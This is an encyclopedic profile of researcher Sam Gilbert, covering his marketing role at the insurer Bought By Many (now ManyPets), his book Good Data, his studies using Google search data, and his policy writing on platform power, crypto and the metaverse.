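# Sam Gilbert: career in data-driven marketing and work as a technology policy researcher

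## From finance and insurance marketing to Cambridge

Sam Gilbert is an entrepreneur and researcher who writes about the politics and economics of digital technology. He worked in consumer finance, then at the data company Experian, and then ran marketing at Bought By Many, an insurance start-up that now trades as ManyPets. He is now an affiliated researcher at the University of Cambridge, a title that does not require a salaried academic post. His book *Good Data* (2021) makes an optimistic case for the growth of digital data, and he has also written about generative AI policy and the power of technology companies.

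According to his profile at the Bennett School of Public Policy, *Sam Gilbert*, Gilbert took a first-class degree in Modern History and English at Oxford. He was Head of Consumer Finance at the bank Santander, then Head of Strategy and Development at Experian, which is best known for the credit records that lenders check. He was then the first employee and Chief Marketing Officer of Bought By Many. He also holds an MPhil, a master's degree, with distinction in International Relations and Politics from Cambridge. Neither the profile nor the shorter biographies from The Conversation and the Economics Observatory's *Sam Gilbert* give years for any of this. The Economics Observatory biography adds that the Experian and Santander jobs were senior ones in product, growth and strategy. The order of those two jobs is inferred from the habit of listing the latest post first.

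### Bought By Many

Steven Mendel, an actuary and former McKinsey consultant, founded the start-up Bought By Many with Guy Farley in 2012. According to London Business School, the idea came to Mendel when he left a company medical scheme and found that the same cover for his family would cost four times as much. Employers can bargain in a way individuals can't because they buy insurance for hundreds of people, and Mendel wondered whether strangers with the same need could bargain together.

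Gilbert was the first employee of Bought By Many, not a founder, although StateUp, an advisory firm he works with, once called him "co-founder" in a notice about one of his policy briefs, apparently by mistake. EQT (2021), an investor in the company, named Mendel and Farley as the founders, as did the company's own text for job-seekers in Escape the City's *Bought By Many*. StateUp itself called Gilbert "Employee No.1" when it announced his appointment and still does on its current page, *Sam Gilbert*. An early profile on the small-business site Startups, *Bought By Many*, put the staff at three, which would fit two founders and one hire, although it names only Mendel.

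Bought By Many was an insurtech, a start-up that uses digital technology to design, sell or run insurance. In its first years it carried no risk and had no policies of its own. Mendel explained in a McKinsey interview, *Playing to connectedness*, that the company started by asking insurers where they wanted more business. Some wanted a particular kind of risk. Others were happy with their customers but paid too much to reach them, and Bought By Many was usually cheaper than a broker or a price comparison site. A third group had gaps in their portfolios. European capital rules let an insurer with a better-balanced spread of risks hold less money in reserve, so customers who filled a gap were worth more to that insurer than to its rivals.

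Bought By Many then looked for customers using search data, the aggregate records of what people type into search engines and how often. It studied the exact wording of searches, such as "travel insurance for diabetics" or "staffie insurance", a search by owners of Staffordshire bull terriers. It also used social media to learn about people's hobbies and problems. When it found a group of people with a shared need that an insurer was willing to cover, it invited them to join a group and negotiated a discount or better terms on their behalf. Members bought directly from the insurer, which paid Bought By Many a commission. The early groups included pug owners, parents of children who played rugby, and residents of the Somerset town of Yeovil. According to BCG's *Steven Mendel on Digital Insurance for the Long Tail*, the service had more than 58,000 members by about 2015. Their average saving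 was 18.6%, according to Bought By Many, the only source for the figure.

Gilbert helped choose the niches. In *Using Google data for policy research* (2019), he recalled using search data seven years earlier to set the product strategy, and finding unmet demand among owners of pugs and cockapoos. This timing places him at the company at or very near its start.

Search data can reveal needs that researchers haven't thought to ask about in a survey. Someone who types "staffie insurance" has named the need unprompted. The search shows interest, but not whether the person would pay or whether an insurer could cover the dog at a price that made sense for both sides, which is presumably why the company started by talking to insurers.

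Group bargaining was also limited because it could get members a better price on an existing policy, but the policy itself was often the problem. Mendel told McKinsey that most policies had hardly changed in 30 years. Pet insurance was already Bought By Many's biggest category, and when the company asked members to rank the features of their cover, they ranked cover for taking a pet to continental Europe as the least useful. Nearly every policy included it, and nobody could opt out. In 2017 the company began to sell pet policies under its own brand, which it said it had designed from more than 40,000 comments by members. Great Lakes, a subsidiary of the German reinsurer Munich Re, underwrote the policies, so Bought By Many still did not carry the risk. No source fully explains the switch, but the size of the category, customers' dislike of the existing product and a willing underwriter seem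 enough to account for it.

### How search advertising works

A company that finds customers through search engines usually has to pay for some of them. Search engines sell advertising space around their ordinary results, one search at a time. The advertiser lists the phrases it wants, writes a short advert for each and sets the most it will pay for a click. When somebody types a matching phrase, the search engine runs an instant auction among the advertisers who want it. An advert's position depends on both the bid and the engine's estimate of the advert's relevance, so the highest bidder does not always come first. The advertiser usually pays only if the person clicks, which is why the arrangement is called pay-per-click. The advertiser then tracks what the visitor does on its site and counts the sales.

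Whether the money was well spent depends on the price of a click and the conversion rate, which is the share of visitors who buy. In an example with invented figures, a pet insurer buys 1,000 clicks at £0.50 each, and 2% of the visitors buy a policy. The insurer spends £500 and gains 20 customers at £25 each. If competitors bid the price of a click up to £5, the same 20 customers cost £250 each. If a customer is worth £100 to the insurer over the life of the policy, the insurer makes money at the first price and loses £150 per customer at the second. To get back to £25 a customer, it would need 20% of visitors to buy.

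This arithmetic helps to explain why a small company would target pug owners. Every large insurer wants to appear when someone searches for "pet insurance", but fewer are likely to bid on a phrase that names a breed. A pug owner who lands on a page about insuring pugs is also probably readier to buy. Both effects lower the cost of acquiring a customer.

Larger firms have automated much of the work. *Hiscox and Croud supercharge PPC results through machine learning*, a case study on Google's marketing site, describes how the insurer Hiscox judged its adverts by cost per action, the amount it spent for each result it wanted, and used software to adjust its bids towards set goals. Google's tools also identified earlier visitors who seemed likely to buy, using signals such as their location, their device and how long they had stayed on the site. Hiscox then aimed adverts at those people, and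 they converted 62% better than standard search. Google sells the tools, so the figure is partly promotional, but the case shows how search advertising can overlap with targeted advertising, in which an advert is shown only to people whose data suggest that they are likely to want the product. A plain search advert responds to what someone has just typed, while targeting also uses what the advertiser or the platform already knows about that person.

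Paid search can also reach only a limited number of customers. In *How to disrupt a category*, a case study by the consumer survey company Attest, a member of Bought By Many's staff said that once a firm ranks first for the searches that matter, it can improve its website but cannot increase the number of people searching. After that, it has to make its name known to people who aren't looking yet.

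Gilbert later argued that targeting makes marketing budgets go further and so helps start-ups and local businesses compete with large incumbents. The Bennett School of Public Policy published his remarks as *Even annoying ads can be good for us* (2021). His own company is decent evidence for this claim. The £5 click fits it less well, because incumbents can bid in the same auction and can afford to lose money on a customer for longer.

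### Growth, a "unicorn" valuation and a new name

The own-brand policies sold quickly. The Sunday Times' *Tech Track 100* (2018), an annual ranking of Britain's fastest-growing private technology companies, put Bought By Many 13th. Its sales had risen by 170.2% a year over three years, from about £1m to £19.7m in the year to March 2018, roughly a twentyfold increase. The company, which supplied the sales figure itself, had 78 staff and was not in profit. FF News' *Bought By Many named fastest growing private insurtech company in the UK* (2018) reported £20m of premium income for the same year, so the "sales" were probably premiums, most of which an intermediary passes on to the insurer. By then the company counted half a million members.

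Premiums kept rising, to £35m in the year to March 2019, £72.1m the following year and £146m in the year to March 2021, according to Dyson and Woleben (2021) of the data firm S&P Global. Investors funded the expansion. The listing site Big Picture's entry *Bought By Many* lists rounds of £7.5m in January 2017, £15m in July 2018 and £78.4m in May 2020. The largest round came in June 2021, when EQT led a $350m round that valued the company at more than $2bn before the new investment. This made it a "unicorn", a private start-up worth over $1bn, though it was still losing money. Global Venturing's *Bought By Many covers series D with $350m* put total funding at more than $480m.

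Gilbert's biographies fairly call the company a "unicorn", but he had probably left a little before it reached that valuation. StateUp's announcement of his appointment, which mentions the 2020 Tech Track list and a book due in April 2021, already describes his marketing job in the past tense.

Bought by Many next changed its name to ManyPets. Luisa Barile, then the finance chief, told Insurance Post in *Bought by Many confirms name change outside of the UK* that the old name reflected the company's origin as a digital broker that gathered people into groups. The company no longer did much of that. The Swedish business changed its name in November 2020, as Insurance Times reported, and the British one followed in spring 2022. Sobers writes in *ManyPets (formerly Bought by Many) insurance review* that the old name lasted until March of that year, while ManyPets (2022) dates the change to April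 and reports that the company insured more than 515,000 pets at the time.

The parent company, Many Group, lost £33m in the year to March 2024 and announced in November 2024 that it would close its American business. It made its first annual profit, £6.25m, in the year to March 2025, on premiums of £232m, according to its announcement on ace.media, *Many Group hits major milestone as it reports £6.25m profit*. For the following year, Many Group (2026) reported a pre-tax profit of about £10m and a 6% rise in premiums to £230m. Since £230m is less than the previous year's £232m, the two totals must have been calculated differently; the earlier one may include American policies. The group now operates only in the UK and insures 378,972 pets, about a quarter fewer than in 2022. An AI claims assistant, Millie, reviews every claim and settles more than half without a person. O'Hanlon (2026) reported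 in *ManyPets launches 'guidance' service on ChatGPT* that the company opened a guidance service inside ChatGPT in September 2026, where customers can read about its lifetime policies.

### Cambridge and StateUp

No published source gives a year for Gilbert's MPhil at Cambridge or a starting date for his affiliation with the Bennett Institute. In a December 2019 post on the Bennett site, Gilbert mentioned a recent training session he had run for the institute's team, so he was working with it in some capacity by then. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2021) described him as an affiliated researcher in a notice for his book dated 1 April, so the formal affiliation had begun by that date, and perhaps a year or more earlier.

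The Bennett Institute for Public Policy is a research institute at the university. The Bennett School of Public Policy is newer and broader, and also offers master's courses and a PhD. The menu on its *Affiliated researchers* page lists the institute under research. The school's newest course, an MPhil in Digital Policy, was due to take its first students in October 2026 (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2025). Gilbert's biographies use both names, and *Sam Gilbert*, from the Cambridge policy network CSaP, gives them side by side. The two names appear to be old and new labels for one affiliation.

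Gilbert has stayed involved in business through StateUp, a firm founded by Tanya Filer that advises governments, international organisations and start-ups on technology for public purposes. He joined as an adviser in late 2020 or early 2021, and his current title is InsurTech and Technology Policy Advisor.

Gilbert's stated research interests have changed. An older version of his Cambridge profile lists the political legitimacy of big technology companies (whether the people subject to their power have reason to accept it) and new methods for social science using Google search data. The current profile still lists the first but replaces the second with the policy implications of generative AI.

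## Good Data and research with search records

Gilbert made his fullest case for optimism about data in *Good Data: An Optimist's Guide to Our Digital Future*, which came out in April 2021. The book is partly a reply to Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School, who uses the term "surveillance capitalism" for an economy that profits from collecting data on behaviour to predict and shape it. In the Bennett Institute's *New book on an optimist’s guide to our digital future* (2021), Gilbert said Zuboff's theory frames much of the policy debate and that there is a more optimistic side to the story.

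### What Gilbert argues

Gilbert defends targeted advertising partly because it helps small firms compete, and his own company's record partly supports this. He also thinks it gives people better adverts. In remarks published by the Bennett School of Public Policy, he said that without it they would see more generic adverts for things like online gaming sites and dating apps. This benefit is modest, and not everyone gets it, because advertisers can use the same tools to find the people most likely to gamble.

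He also thinks critics misdescribe what technology companies do with data. In *An optimist's view*, an interview on the podcast The Rights Track, host Todd Landman gave the example of searching Google for a flannel shirt and seeing adverts for the shop on Facebook the next day, which marketers call retargeting. Gilbert explained that advertising platforms combine data from several sources and auction the right to reach people who seem interested in a product. He added that people in the debate tend to confuse what Facebook, Google and Amazon do with data inside their own services with what happens to data that flows into the wider market. For example, an insurer can pay Facebook to show an advert to pug owners without receiving a list of them.

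Gilbert also rejects the comparison of Facebook to a panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard can watch any inmate and no inmate can tell when. According to Eden (2021), in *Book Review*, a hostile review on Eden's own blog, Gilbert argues that users can look back, because they can see what Mark Zuckerberg has liked on his page and can pay to target him with an advert. Eden objects that Zuckerberg curates his page carefully and that many Facebook engineers keep theirs private. The objection seems right, because the point of the panopticon is that one side sees far more than the other, and a founder's public page reveals almost nothing about what the company knows.

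Gilbert wants more data made public, and he had already asked Google for this a year before the book, during the first wave of Covid-19. In *How can Google search help with the Covid-19 response?*, Gilbert (2020) welcomed the reports on people's movements that Google had begun to publish. He also urged the company to bring back Google Correlate, a discontinued research tool, and to give researchers wider access to search data. Eden reports that the book ends by proposing that big technology firms open their data to help solve large problems, and remarks that this would help advertisers too. That is true, but it would also give small firms and public bodies some of the data that only the largest companies now have. Companies could release counts of how many people searched for a phrase without exposing anyone in particular, but a record of one person's searches can reveal a great deal.

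Gilbert doesn't think openness alone will deal with the power of these companies. In *Should Governments Be Data-Optimists?*, an article for StateUp, he wrote that competition law and data protection were not enough either, and that policymakers also needed a way to judge whether a company's power was legitimate.

### Zuboff's case and the problem of consent

Zuboff objects first to how companies get their data. On Mozilla's podcast *The Surveillance Economy* (2019), she said that companies had "unilaterally claimed" private human experience for the market and renamed it behavioural data. In a radio interview on Le Show (2019), she said that companies then use machine learning to turn the data into predictions of what people will do, and sell the predictions. According to her, the first market for these predictions was online targeted advertising, which she said Google invented in 2000 and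 2001.

On this account, a company can be a surveillance capitalist without selling a list of names. Zuboff objects to the taking of the data and to the sale of predictions made from it. Distinguishing data that stays inside Facebook from data that leaves it therefore corrects a common misunderstanding but doesn't answer her objections.

Zuboff has the better argument on consent. The man who searched for a flannel shirt may have clicked "accept" on a notice at some point, but it is hard to say that he agreed to let Facebook use the search. Eden writes that Gilbert compares users who "donate" their data to people who donate their organs. The comparison is partly right, because in both cases a person can help strangers while giving up little. But an organ donor knows what the organ is for and can refuse without losing anything, while a Facebook user usually knows much less and has often had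 to give up the service to refuse. *Good surveillance?*, a later article by Gilbert, explicitly sets aside the question of whether collecting such data infringes rights so badly that no amount of good could justify it.

Gilbert is more convincing about manipulation. Facebook's targeting can be amazingly powerful and the fears about it still overblown, though Eden sees a contradiction in his saying both. Suppose 2% of an advertiser's visitors buy, and targeting raises that share by 62%, the improvement in Google's case study of the insurer Hiscox, to about 3.2%. The increase is worth a lot to the advertiser, but almost 97 visitors in 100 still don't buy. These averages don't measure the effect on the few people who are easiest to sway, though, and an online casino may need only those people.

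### Reviews, endorsements and Gilbert's own stake

Eden's one-word verdict on the book was "Rubbish". He found it charmingly written but thought it contained no real research beyond personal anecdotes. More seriously, he says that Gilbert praises predictive policing without addressing how algorithms can discriminate, and that he treats Facebook's part in the ethnic killings in Burma as an engineering problem to be solved. If Eden's account is fair, this is a weak part of the book, because the people harmed in such cases are rarely the ones who benefit.

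The Financial Times took more interest. Hachette, the publisher, advertises *Good Data* on its website as an "FT Business Book of the Month", though that label doesn't assess the book's argument. Diane Coyle, an economist at the Bennett Institute, chose it as one of the year's best economics books for Five Books' *The Best Books of 2021*, and disclosed that Gilbert was a colleague. She had also endorsed it at its launch as "an invigorating blast of common sense". Her opinion is informed but less independent than Eden's.

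Gilbert is open about having made his living from advertising. His publisher promotes him as a "tech insider", and Eden complains that the book contains too much about his career, including how he grew rich by targeting disabled people through Facebook. (This may refer to Bought By Many's interest in customers with medical conditions, such as diabetics.) Eden sums up the argument as "how bad can it really be if it made me a lot of money?" This is a caricature, but it has some truth, because a marketer's experience is good evidence that targeting sells insurance but much weaker evidence that the people who see the adverts are better off.

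### What searches can reveal

Even Eden thought the part of the book on finding business opportunities in search data was "reasonably good". Gilbert had used such data to choose products at Bought By Many, and by 2019 he was trying to interest social scientists in it. He reviewed the academic literature with SAGE Ocean, part of the publisher SAGE, and found 265 peer-reviewed articles that used Google search data. Many dealt with public health and a few with economics, but almost none with sociology, psychology or political science. Gilbert suspected that most researchers didn't know how to get the data. In his own work he had used it to compare public interest in parties and their leaders across 60 states, and to predict the results of party leadership contests.

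The main tool is Google Trends, a free service with data back to 2004. It shows the popularity of a search relative to all searches in the same place and period, on a scale where the highest point is 100. This can mislead a careless user. If a phrase stays at 1,000 searches a day while total searches double from one million to two million, its line falls from 100 to 50. Gilbert also recommends AnswerThePublic, which collects the endings that Google suggests when someone begins to type a question.

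In March 2020, Gilbert and Bill Lampos, a computer scientist at University College London, both noticed a spike in Italian searches for "perdita olfatto", or loss of smell. Several days later, British doctors announced that loss of smell was a symptom of Covid-19. Public Health England did not acknowledge the link until 18 May. Gilbert (2020) reported in *In a pandemic, what use is Google?* that Lampos's team could use searches to predict case numbers up to 14 days ahead. In *Could search engines predict the spread of coronavirus?*, the BBC technology programme Click covered the same pattern in Britain, where searches for loss of taste and smell were peaking before lockdown.

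News coverage complicates this research, because people also search for symptoms they have just heard about. Lampos's model adjusted statistically for media coverage. Patrick Berlinquette, a search marketer, chose his phrases to reduce the problem, counting "I can't smell" but not "anosmia", the medical term, which a healthy person might look up after reading an article. He got his data by bidding for adverts on these phrases, which showed where the searches came from in much finer detail than Google Trends does.

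These precautions may not be enough. Google Flu Trends, the best-known earlier attempt to track illness through searches, failed to predict the peak of the 2013 flu season. Gilbert responded that search data should complement other methods, not replace them, and that smell searches might no longer work in three years' time. Five months later, *Tracking COVID-19 using taste and smell loss Google searches* (Asseo, Fierro and colleagues, 2020) compared searches for loss of taste and smell with searches for loss of sight and hearing, which are not considered symptoms of Covid-19. It concluded that the method was not a reliable way to track the disease.

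Searchers are not a representative sample of the public either. Gilbert suggested that smell searches in Tanzania pointed to many times more cases than the 509 on record. Such a signal would be most useful in a country with little testing, but fewer people there are online and researchers have the least data to check it against. IZA World of Labor also warns that a keyword's meaning can change over time and vary by region.

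Search data seems a safer guide to what people want to know than to who is ill, because someone who searches for a question wants an answer whether or not the news prompted it. In April 2020, the three most common British searches beginning "Can coronavirus" were about whether it could live on food, paper or cardboard. Gilbert put his collections of such questions in the Coronavirus Tech Handbook, an open online resource, and suggested that search marketers help government websites answer them.

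Researchers still use search data where surveys may be unreliable. *Google search data for psychological scientists* (Moon and Barlev, 2026) cites work on wartime Russia, where people may be afraid to answer a pollster honestly. Searches there showed political dissent, financial stress and falling well-being. Roberto Foa, who had studied mood during the pandemic with Gilbert, was one of the researchers on that work.

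### Mood during the pandemic

Many studies found that people felt worse after lockdowns began than they had before the pandemic. Most couldn't tell whether the lockdown or the virus was to blame, because they compared one survey taken before both began with one taken after. Foa, Fabian and Gilbert (2022), in *Subjective well-being during the 2020–21 global coronavirus pandemic*, tried to separate the two with more frequent data. Their data, from July 2019 to June 2021, came from a weekly YouGov survey that asked roughly 2,000 people in Great Britain which moods they had felt, and from Google Trends for the UK, Ireland, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

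They first checked whether searches could stand in for the survey by comparing the two over 50 weeks in Britain. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, searches about boredom tracked reported boredom at 0.85. Frustration scored 0.65, sadness 0.55, fear 0.49, stress 0.46 and apathy 0.44. Loneliness scored 0.01, and searches did not track any of the positive moods. Searches about happiness included "happy birthday", possibly because the government had told people to wash their hands for as long as it takes to sing the song twice.

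Foa and colleagues therefore built an index of negative moods only, and gave more weight to the searches that matched the survey best. The index correlated with the survey's total for negative moods at 0.92 and stayed close to it the following year, which suggests they hadn't simply fitted it to the first year's data. But it is a poorer guide to how much those moods matter to people. The weights are the squares of the scores, so boredom counts nearly four times as much as apathy, and loneliness doesn't count at all. In the survey, loneliness accounted for 13% of what moods could explain about people's satisfaction with life, and boredom for only 3%.

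In the British survey, mood fell sharply between 5 and 26 March 2020, mostly before the lockdown took effect, and then began to recover. The search index showed a similar pattern in the other countries. At its peak it reached 4.3 in the UK and 3.3 in the US, but only 2.5 in Australia, which locked down without a large epidemic. (Foa and colleagues describe the British figure as a multiple of the normal level in one place and as standard deviations above it in another.)

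They then estimated a model for all six countries:

*negative mood = constant + b₁ × negative mood a week earlier + b₂ × in lockdown + b₃ × log of daily deaths per million + b₄ × log of days since lockdown began + b₅ × after lockdown + b₆ × log of days since restrictions eased + error*

Versions of the model without the first term gave similar results. Over the whole two years, being in lockdown was associated with a worse mood (b₂ = 0.85). But lockdowns happened only during the pandemic, so this partly compares the pandemic with normal life. When Foa and colleagues used only the data from February 2020 onwards, b₂ fell to 0.34 and was no longer statistically significant. Mood also improved as a lockdown went on, and returned to its usual level within three weeks. A rise in deaths from none to 10.5 a day per million people, a level the US reached, would move a country from the middle of the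 range of negative mood to the 90th percentile.

Foa and colleagues conclude that lockdowns probably eased the distress the pandemic caused, but accept that their data can't prove it. People might instead have got used to the situation. The first term in the model allows for this, but it mostly picks up quick adjustments, and people who took a month to adapt would look much like people the lockdown had reassured. The model also can't show whether people felt better because they had started to break the rules. The sample of six countries is small for this kind of statistical test, and all six are English-speaking.

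The differences by age are more persuasive. Young adults had the most social life to lose, but their mood moved with the national average. The mood of people over 65, who were in far more danger from the virus, fell further as it spread and started to recover almost as soon as each lockdown began.

Warwick Business School reported a gloomier study, also based on Google Trends, which suggested that lockdown had "severely affected" mental health. Compared with the same period in 2019, European searches about boredom rose by 93%, about loneliness by 40% and about worry by 27%. Searches about stress, divorce and suicide fell. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because boredom and loneliness also rose at first in the British survey before falling back, and a comparison with the year before can't separate the effects of lockdown from those of the virus. The rise in searches about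 loneliness is also hard to interpret because these searches matched people's answers to YouGov so badly.

### Targeted adverts and the global south

In a 2021 talk at Jesus College, Cambridge's *Good Data* event, Gilbert asked whether targeted advertising might contribute to global justice. He estimated that contribution in a 2024 article in the policy journal Intermedia. He starts from the fact that advertisers pay Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, far more to reach a German than an Egyptian, although both get the same service. He takes Meta's average revenue per user in 2021, $43.60, as the value of that service to each user. On that assumption, users who bring in more than the average subsidise those who bring in less.

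| Region | Users (millions) | Revenue per user | Above or below average | Revenue minus an equal share of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Canada | 255 | $202.12 | +$158.52 | +$175.80 |
| Europe | 411 | $70.78 | +$27.18 | +$44.47 |
| Asia-Pacific | 1,158 | $23.09 | −$20.51 | −$3.23 |
| Rest of the world | 881 | $12.02 | −$31.58 | −$14.29 |

Multiplying the differences by the number of users gives a transfer of about $51.5bn from north to south, slightly more than the $47.8bn the US government spent on foreign aid that year.

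The pattern is real, but Gilbert's total is on the high side. No money reaches anyone in Egypt, and nobody knows whether the service is worth $43.60 to the average user there. A stricter measure is the amount by which the poorer regions fail to cover their costs, which on Gilbert's figures is about $16bn, less than a third of his estimate. That figure depends on each user costing Meta the same, but Gilbert thinks users in the south may cost more because of the cables and phone masts Meta has paid for. His "global south" also includes all of Asia and Oceania, and therefore Japan and Australia.

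His practical worry is that the EU or the US will ban advertising of this kind and that Meta will charge users instead. Relative to income, a yearly fee of $43.60 would be 32 times more expensive for the average Indian than for the average American. Meta could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does, but Netflix's customers are still mostly affluent. Gilbert gives less attention to the obvious alternative, adverts matched to the page rather than the person. He thinks Meta's shareholders would not accept the lost revenue. They might dislike it, but the company took in about $47bn more than it spent in 2021, so it could have earned less without needing to charge users.

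Gilbert also suggests that the arrangement satisfies the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. But Rawls put basic liberties ahead of that principle, so a critic who thinks surveillance violates a basic liberty would reject the argument whatever the economic benefits.

The article is more guarded than the book in some ways. Gilbert accepts "surveillance" as a convenient label, although in the book he discussed whether the word fits. He grants that users in poorer countries would also gain from limits on tracking, perhaps more than users in rich countries, since there are more of them. He still believes that targeted advertising does little harm to freedom, but admits that this is a minority view. He asks lawmakers to consider the harm that limits on tracking could do to poorer users and to avoid an outright ban.

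## Writing on platform power, online safety, crypto and the metaverse

Gilbert worked with Amanda Greene, a philosopher at University College London, on the test of legitimacy that he called for in his StateUp article. Greene presented an early version at Harvard in November 2021, and the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* published the finished paper in 2024. Gilbert's policy papers from these years address narrower questions, and several of his forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

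### A theory of digital power

Political theorists often describe power as either sovereign or structural. Sovereign power belongs to a ruler who gives commands and can punish people who disobey. Structural power lies in social and economic arrangements that limit what people can do, even if nobody gives them an order. In a town with one employer, for example, workers may accept low wages without anyone threatening them.

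Both models are partly right about Meta. It can ban a user much as a ruler banishes a subject, and a small business may feel it has no choice but to be on Facebook. But *Social Media and Mass Empowerment* (Greene and Gilbert, 2024) argues that both models miss something crucial, the new powers Meta gives its users through "minimalist permission structures", meaning systems with few rules about who may do what.

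A Facebook group shows how this could work. Any user can start one, choose who joins and remove people, and Meta doesn't specify what it is for. Suppose some neighbours start a group to give away furniture. They come to agree that the first person to comment gets the sofa, and that anyone who fails to collect twice has to leave. Without Meta designing any of this, the group now has rules and an administrator whose decisions people accept.

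Greene and Gilbert draw on two philosophers to explain this process. John Searle argued that institutions exist because people collectively accept them. A banknote, for example, lets its holder buy things only because everyone treats it as money. H. L. A. Hart pointed out that some legal rules give people powers, such as the power to marry or make a will, rather than commands. Similarly, a platform's loose permissions let users develop new norms, and once people recognise those norms, new powers and institutions follow.

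A system that people can use for almost anything is also hard to steer. Greene and Gilbert therefore propose a "custodial" framework, which would make a company responsible for the patterns of empowerment it sustains. Gilbert drew on the theory in *The Online Safety Bill* (2022), a policy brief with Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge and Edinburgh. They cite the use of Facebook and WhatsApp groups to incite and coordinate the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar. Neither older model fits this case well, because Meta didn't order anyone to attack the Rohingya, and the harm didn't come from Facebook limiting what the attackers could do. On the custodial view, Meta gave people an easy and powerful way to organise and kept it running, so it was responsible for dealing with what they did with it. The custodial view is a better answer than the engineering fix that Eden found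 in *Good Data*.

The theory also continues Gilbert's argument with Zuboff. According to Harvard's *More Data, More Power?* (2021), Greene's talk questioned the assumption that companies like Facebook are powerful because they hold so much data, and that limiting data collection would therefore fix the problem. The Myanmar case supports her, because people could have organised in groups even if Facebook had kept no advertising profiles. But Facebook also uses data to decide which posts to show people, which is a way of steering, so "unsteerable" describes a private group better than it does the news feed.

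Abiri and Guidi (2023) argue in *From a Network to a Dilemma* that platforms have tried to win acceptance by copying older institutions, and that their present claims to legitimacy fail. A platform can set up something like a supreme court, but people accept a real court partly because it belongs to a state whose laws they regard as their own. Fair procedures don't justify Mark Zuckerberg having that power in the first place. Platforms can't convincingly present themselves as ordinary companies or news organisations either, because they are "too public to be fully private" and too interested in profit for people to believe they serve the public.

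Greene and Gilbert judge a company's legitimacy by what it takes responsibility for, while Abiri and Guidi ask who gave it authority. The second question is awkward for the custodial framework, because a custodian usually looks after something for somebody who can dismiss them, and Facebook's users can't dismiss Zuckerberg. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews its decisions about content, is the nearest thing to a test. In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, Douek (2024) credits the board with meaningful independence and reforms but, as her title makes clear, doesn't think this has made Meta legitimate. A custodian may need a public body that can overrule it. *Platform Legitimacy Between Rights and Rule* (2026), an article listed on PhilPeople, goes further and ties a platform's legitimacy to when public authorities may interfere with the platform.

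### Ethics inside the company

Gilbert had earlier put more faith in companies' own decisions. In 2020 he and Peter Williamson wrote *Data Ethics and Multinational Technology Companies* for the UK-China Global Issues Dialogue Centre at Jesus College, Cambridge. They asked which ethical problems should worry technology companies most, and whether a company that works in many countries can have one set of standards. Gilbert summarised the findings in *Big Tech and Data Ethics* (2020).

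Gilbert and Williamson reviewed the academic literature and found seven main themes, including privacy, biased algorithms, job losses and the danger a superintelligent machine might pose to humanity. They then used Google Trends to see which themes the public cared about. They concluded that technology executives gave too much attention to superintelligence and too little to whether automated decisions were fair. Search data is weak evidence for this, because a risk can be serious even if few people search for it, and someone unfairly refused a loan by an algorithm may not know there is anything to search for.

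They argued that cultural differences in ethics do not rule out a global approach to standards. Their case study was Shanghai Roadway, once the Chinese subsidiary of the business information company Dun & Bradstreet. They argued that Confucian and Judaeo-Christian ethics could both give grounds for condemning the way it collected personal data, though the grounds would differ. This one case shows that such agreement is possible, but agreement on privacy from the state, for instance, would be harder to reach than agreement on a company's misuse of data.

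They advised companies to give ethics boards a formal role in decisions, give people more control over their data, and look for agreement across traditions when helping to set global rules. They preferred virtue ethics, which focuses on good character, to utilitarianism, because the consequences of decisions about data are hard to calculate. They wanted each company to ask "What kind of company should we be?" Their example was Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack. It debated this question in public before changing its position on serving 8chan, a message board associated with white supremacists. The question is a good one, but companies answer it for themselves, and by 2022 Gilbert was defending a law that would let a regulator check the answer.

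### Crypto and web3

In March 2022 Gilbert wrote *Crypto, Web3 and the Metaverse*, a Bennett Institute guide that explains these ideas to policymakers and discusses what their spread means for policy. Web3 is a proposed version of the web in which blockchains, shared databases that no single company controls, would handle payments, contracts and ownership. The metaverse is a lasting virtual world with its own economy, which any number of people could enter at once through virtual reality.

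It begins with the ideological origins of crypto, which Gilbert also discussed a few months later. Bitcoin appeared after the 2008 financial crisis as a way to bypass the banks, and its creator put a *Times* headline about a second bank bailout into the first block of data. In *Crypto populism* (2022), Gilbert took the headline as a sign that the creator thought financial elites served themselves, a view populist politicians shared. Citing the scholar David Golumbia, he added that crypto's deeper roots were libertarian. The LPE Project's *How the Left Lost the Plot on Crypto* traces the movement to the "cypherpunks" of the 1980s and 1990s, cryptographers and privacy activists who feared both corporate control and state surveillance. This history helps explain why web3's supporters promised to free people from technology companies as well as banks.

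Apple and Google took up to 30% of app developers' revenue, and web3 supporters wanted to replace such middlemen with distributed autonomous organisations (DAOs). These are online cooperatives whose rules run automatically as computer code and whose members vote on everything else. In *Policymakers, web3, and the metaverse* (2022), Gilbert said it wasn't clear what DAOs would add to existing options, such as unions and seats for workers on company boards. He still thought competition authorities should consider DAOs.

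He was more worried about ordinary buyers. Twenty-four European football clubs had launched "fan tokens", which gave supporters votes on matters such as the music at matches. Fans had to buy the tokens with a cryptocurrency, and speculators could trade them. Gilbert wanted regulators to protect fans from losses while keeping any benefit from giving them a say. He also asked whether non-fungible tokens (NFTs), blockchain records of who owns a digital item, should count as financial assets, and how to tax them. Above all, he told policymakers to look at who gained from the excitement: venture capital funds, which had more money than good investments, and people who already held cryptocurrency, who needed new buyers.

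This advice has held up well. By July 2022 crypto prices had crashed, and Gilbert expected that most of the estimated 2.3 million British investors had lost much of the value of their holdings. Web3 has mostly failed as an alternative to the technology giants, and no DAO has replaced Apple's App Store, Spotify or Uber. Crypto survived as something to speculate on, which Gilbert had warned about. Bitcoin later reached new highs, and the industry gained real influence in Washington.

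British regulators took up the subject slowly. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, made up of the competition, financial, data and communications regulators, held a symposium and published its *Insight Paper on Web3*. In June 2025 the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority were still making proposals, according to the industry group Owl Explains (2025).

### The metaverse

Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021 and said it would spend an extra $10bn a year on technology for the metaverse. In *The Political Economy of the Metaverse* (2022), written for Ifri, a French institute of international relations, Gilbert examined what a metaverse would require, who would run it and whether Europe could lead it. His main conclusion was that the metaverse did not exist and would take decades to build. Ifri also published the paper in French as *L'économie politique du métavers*.

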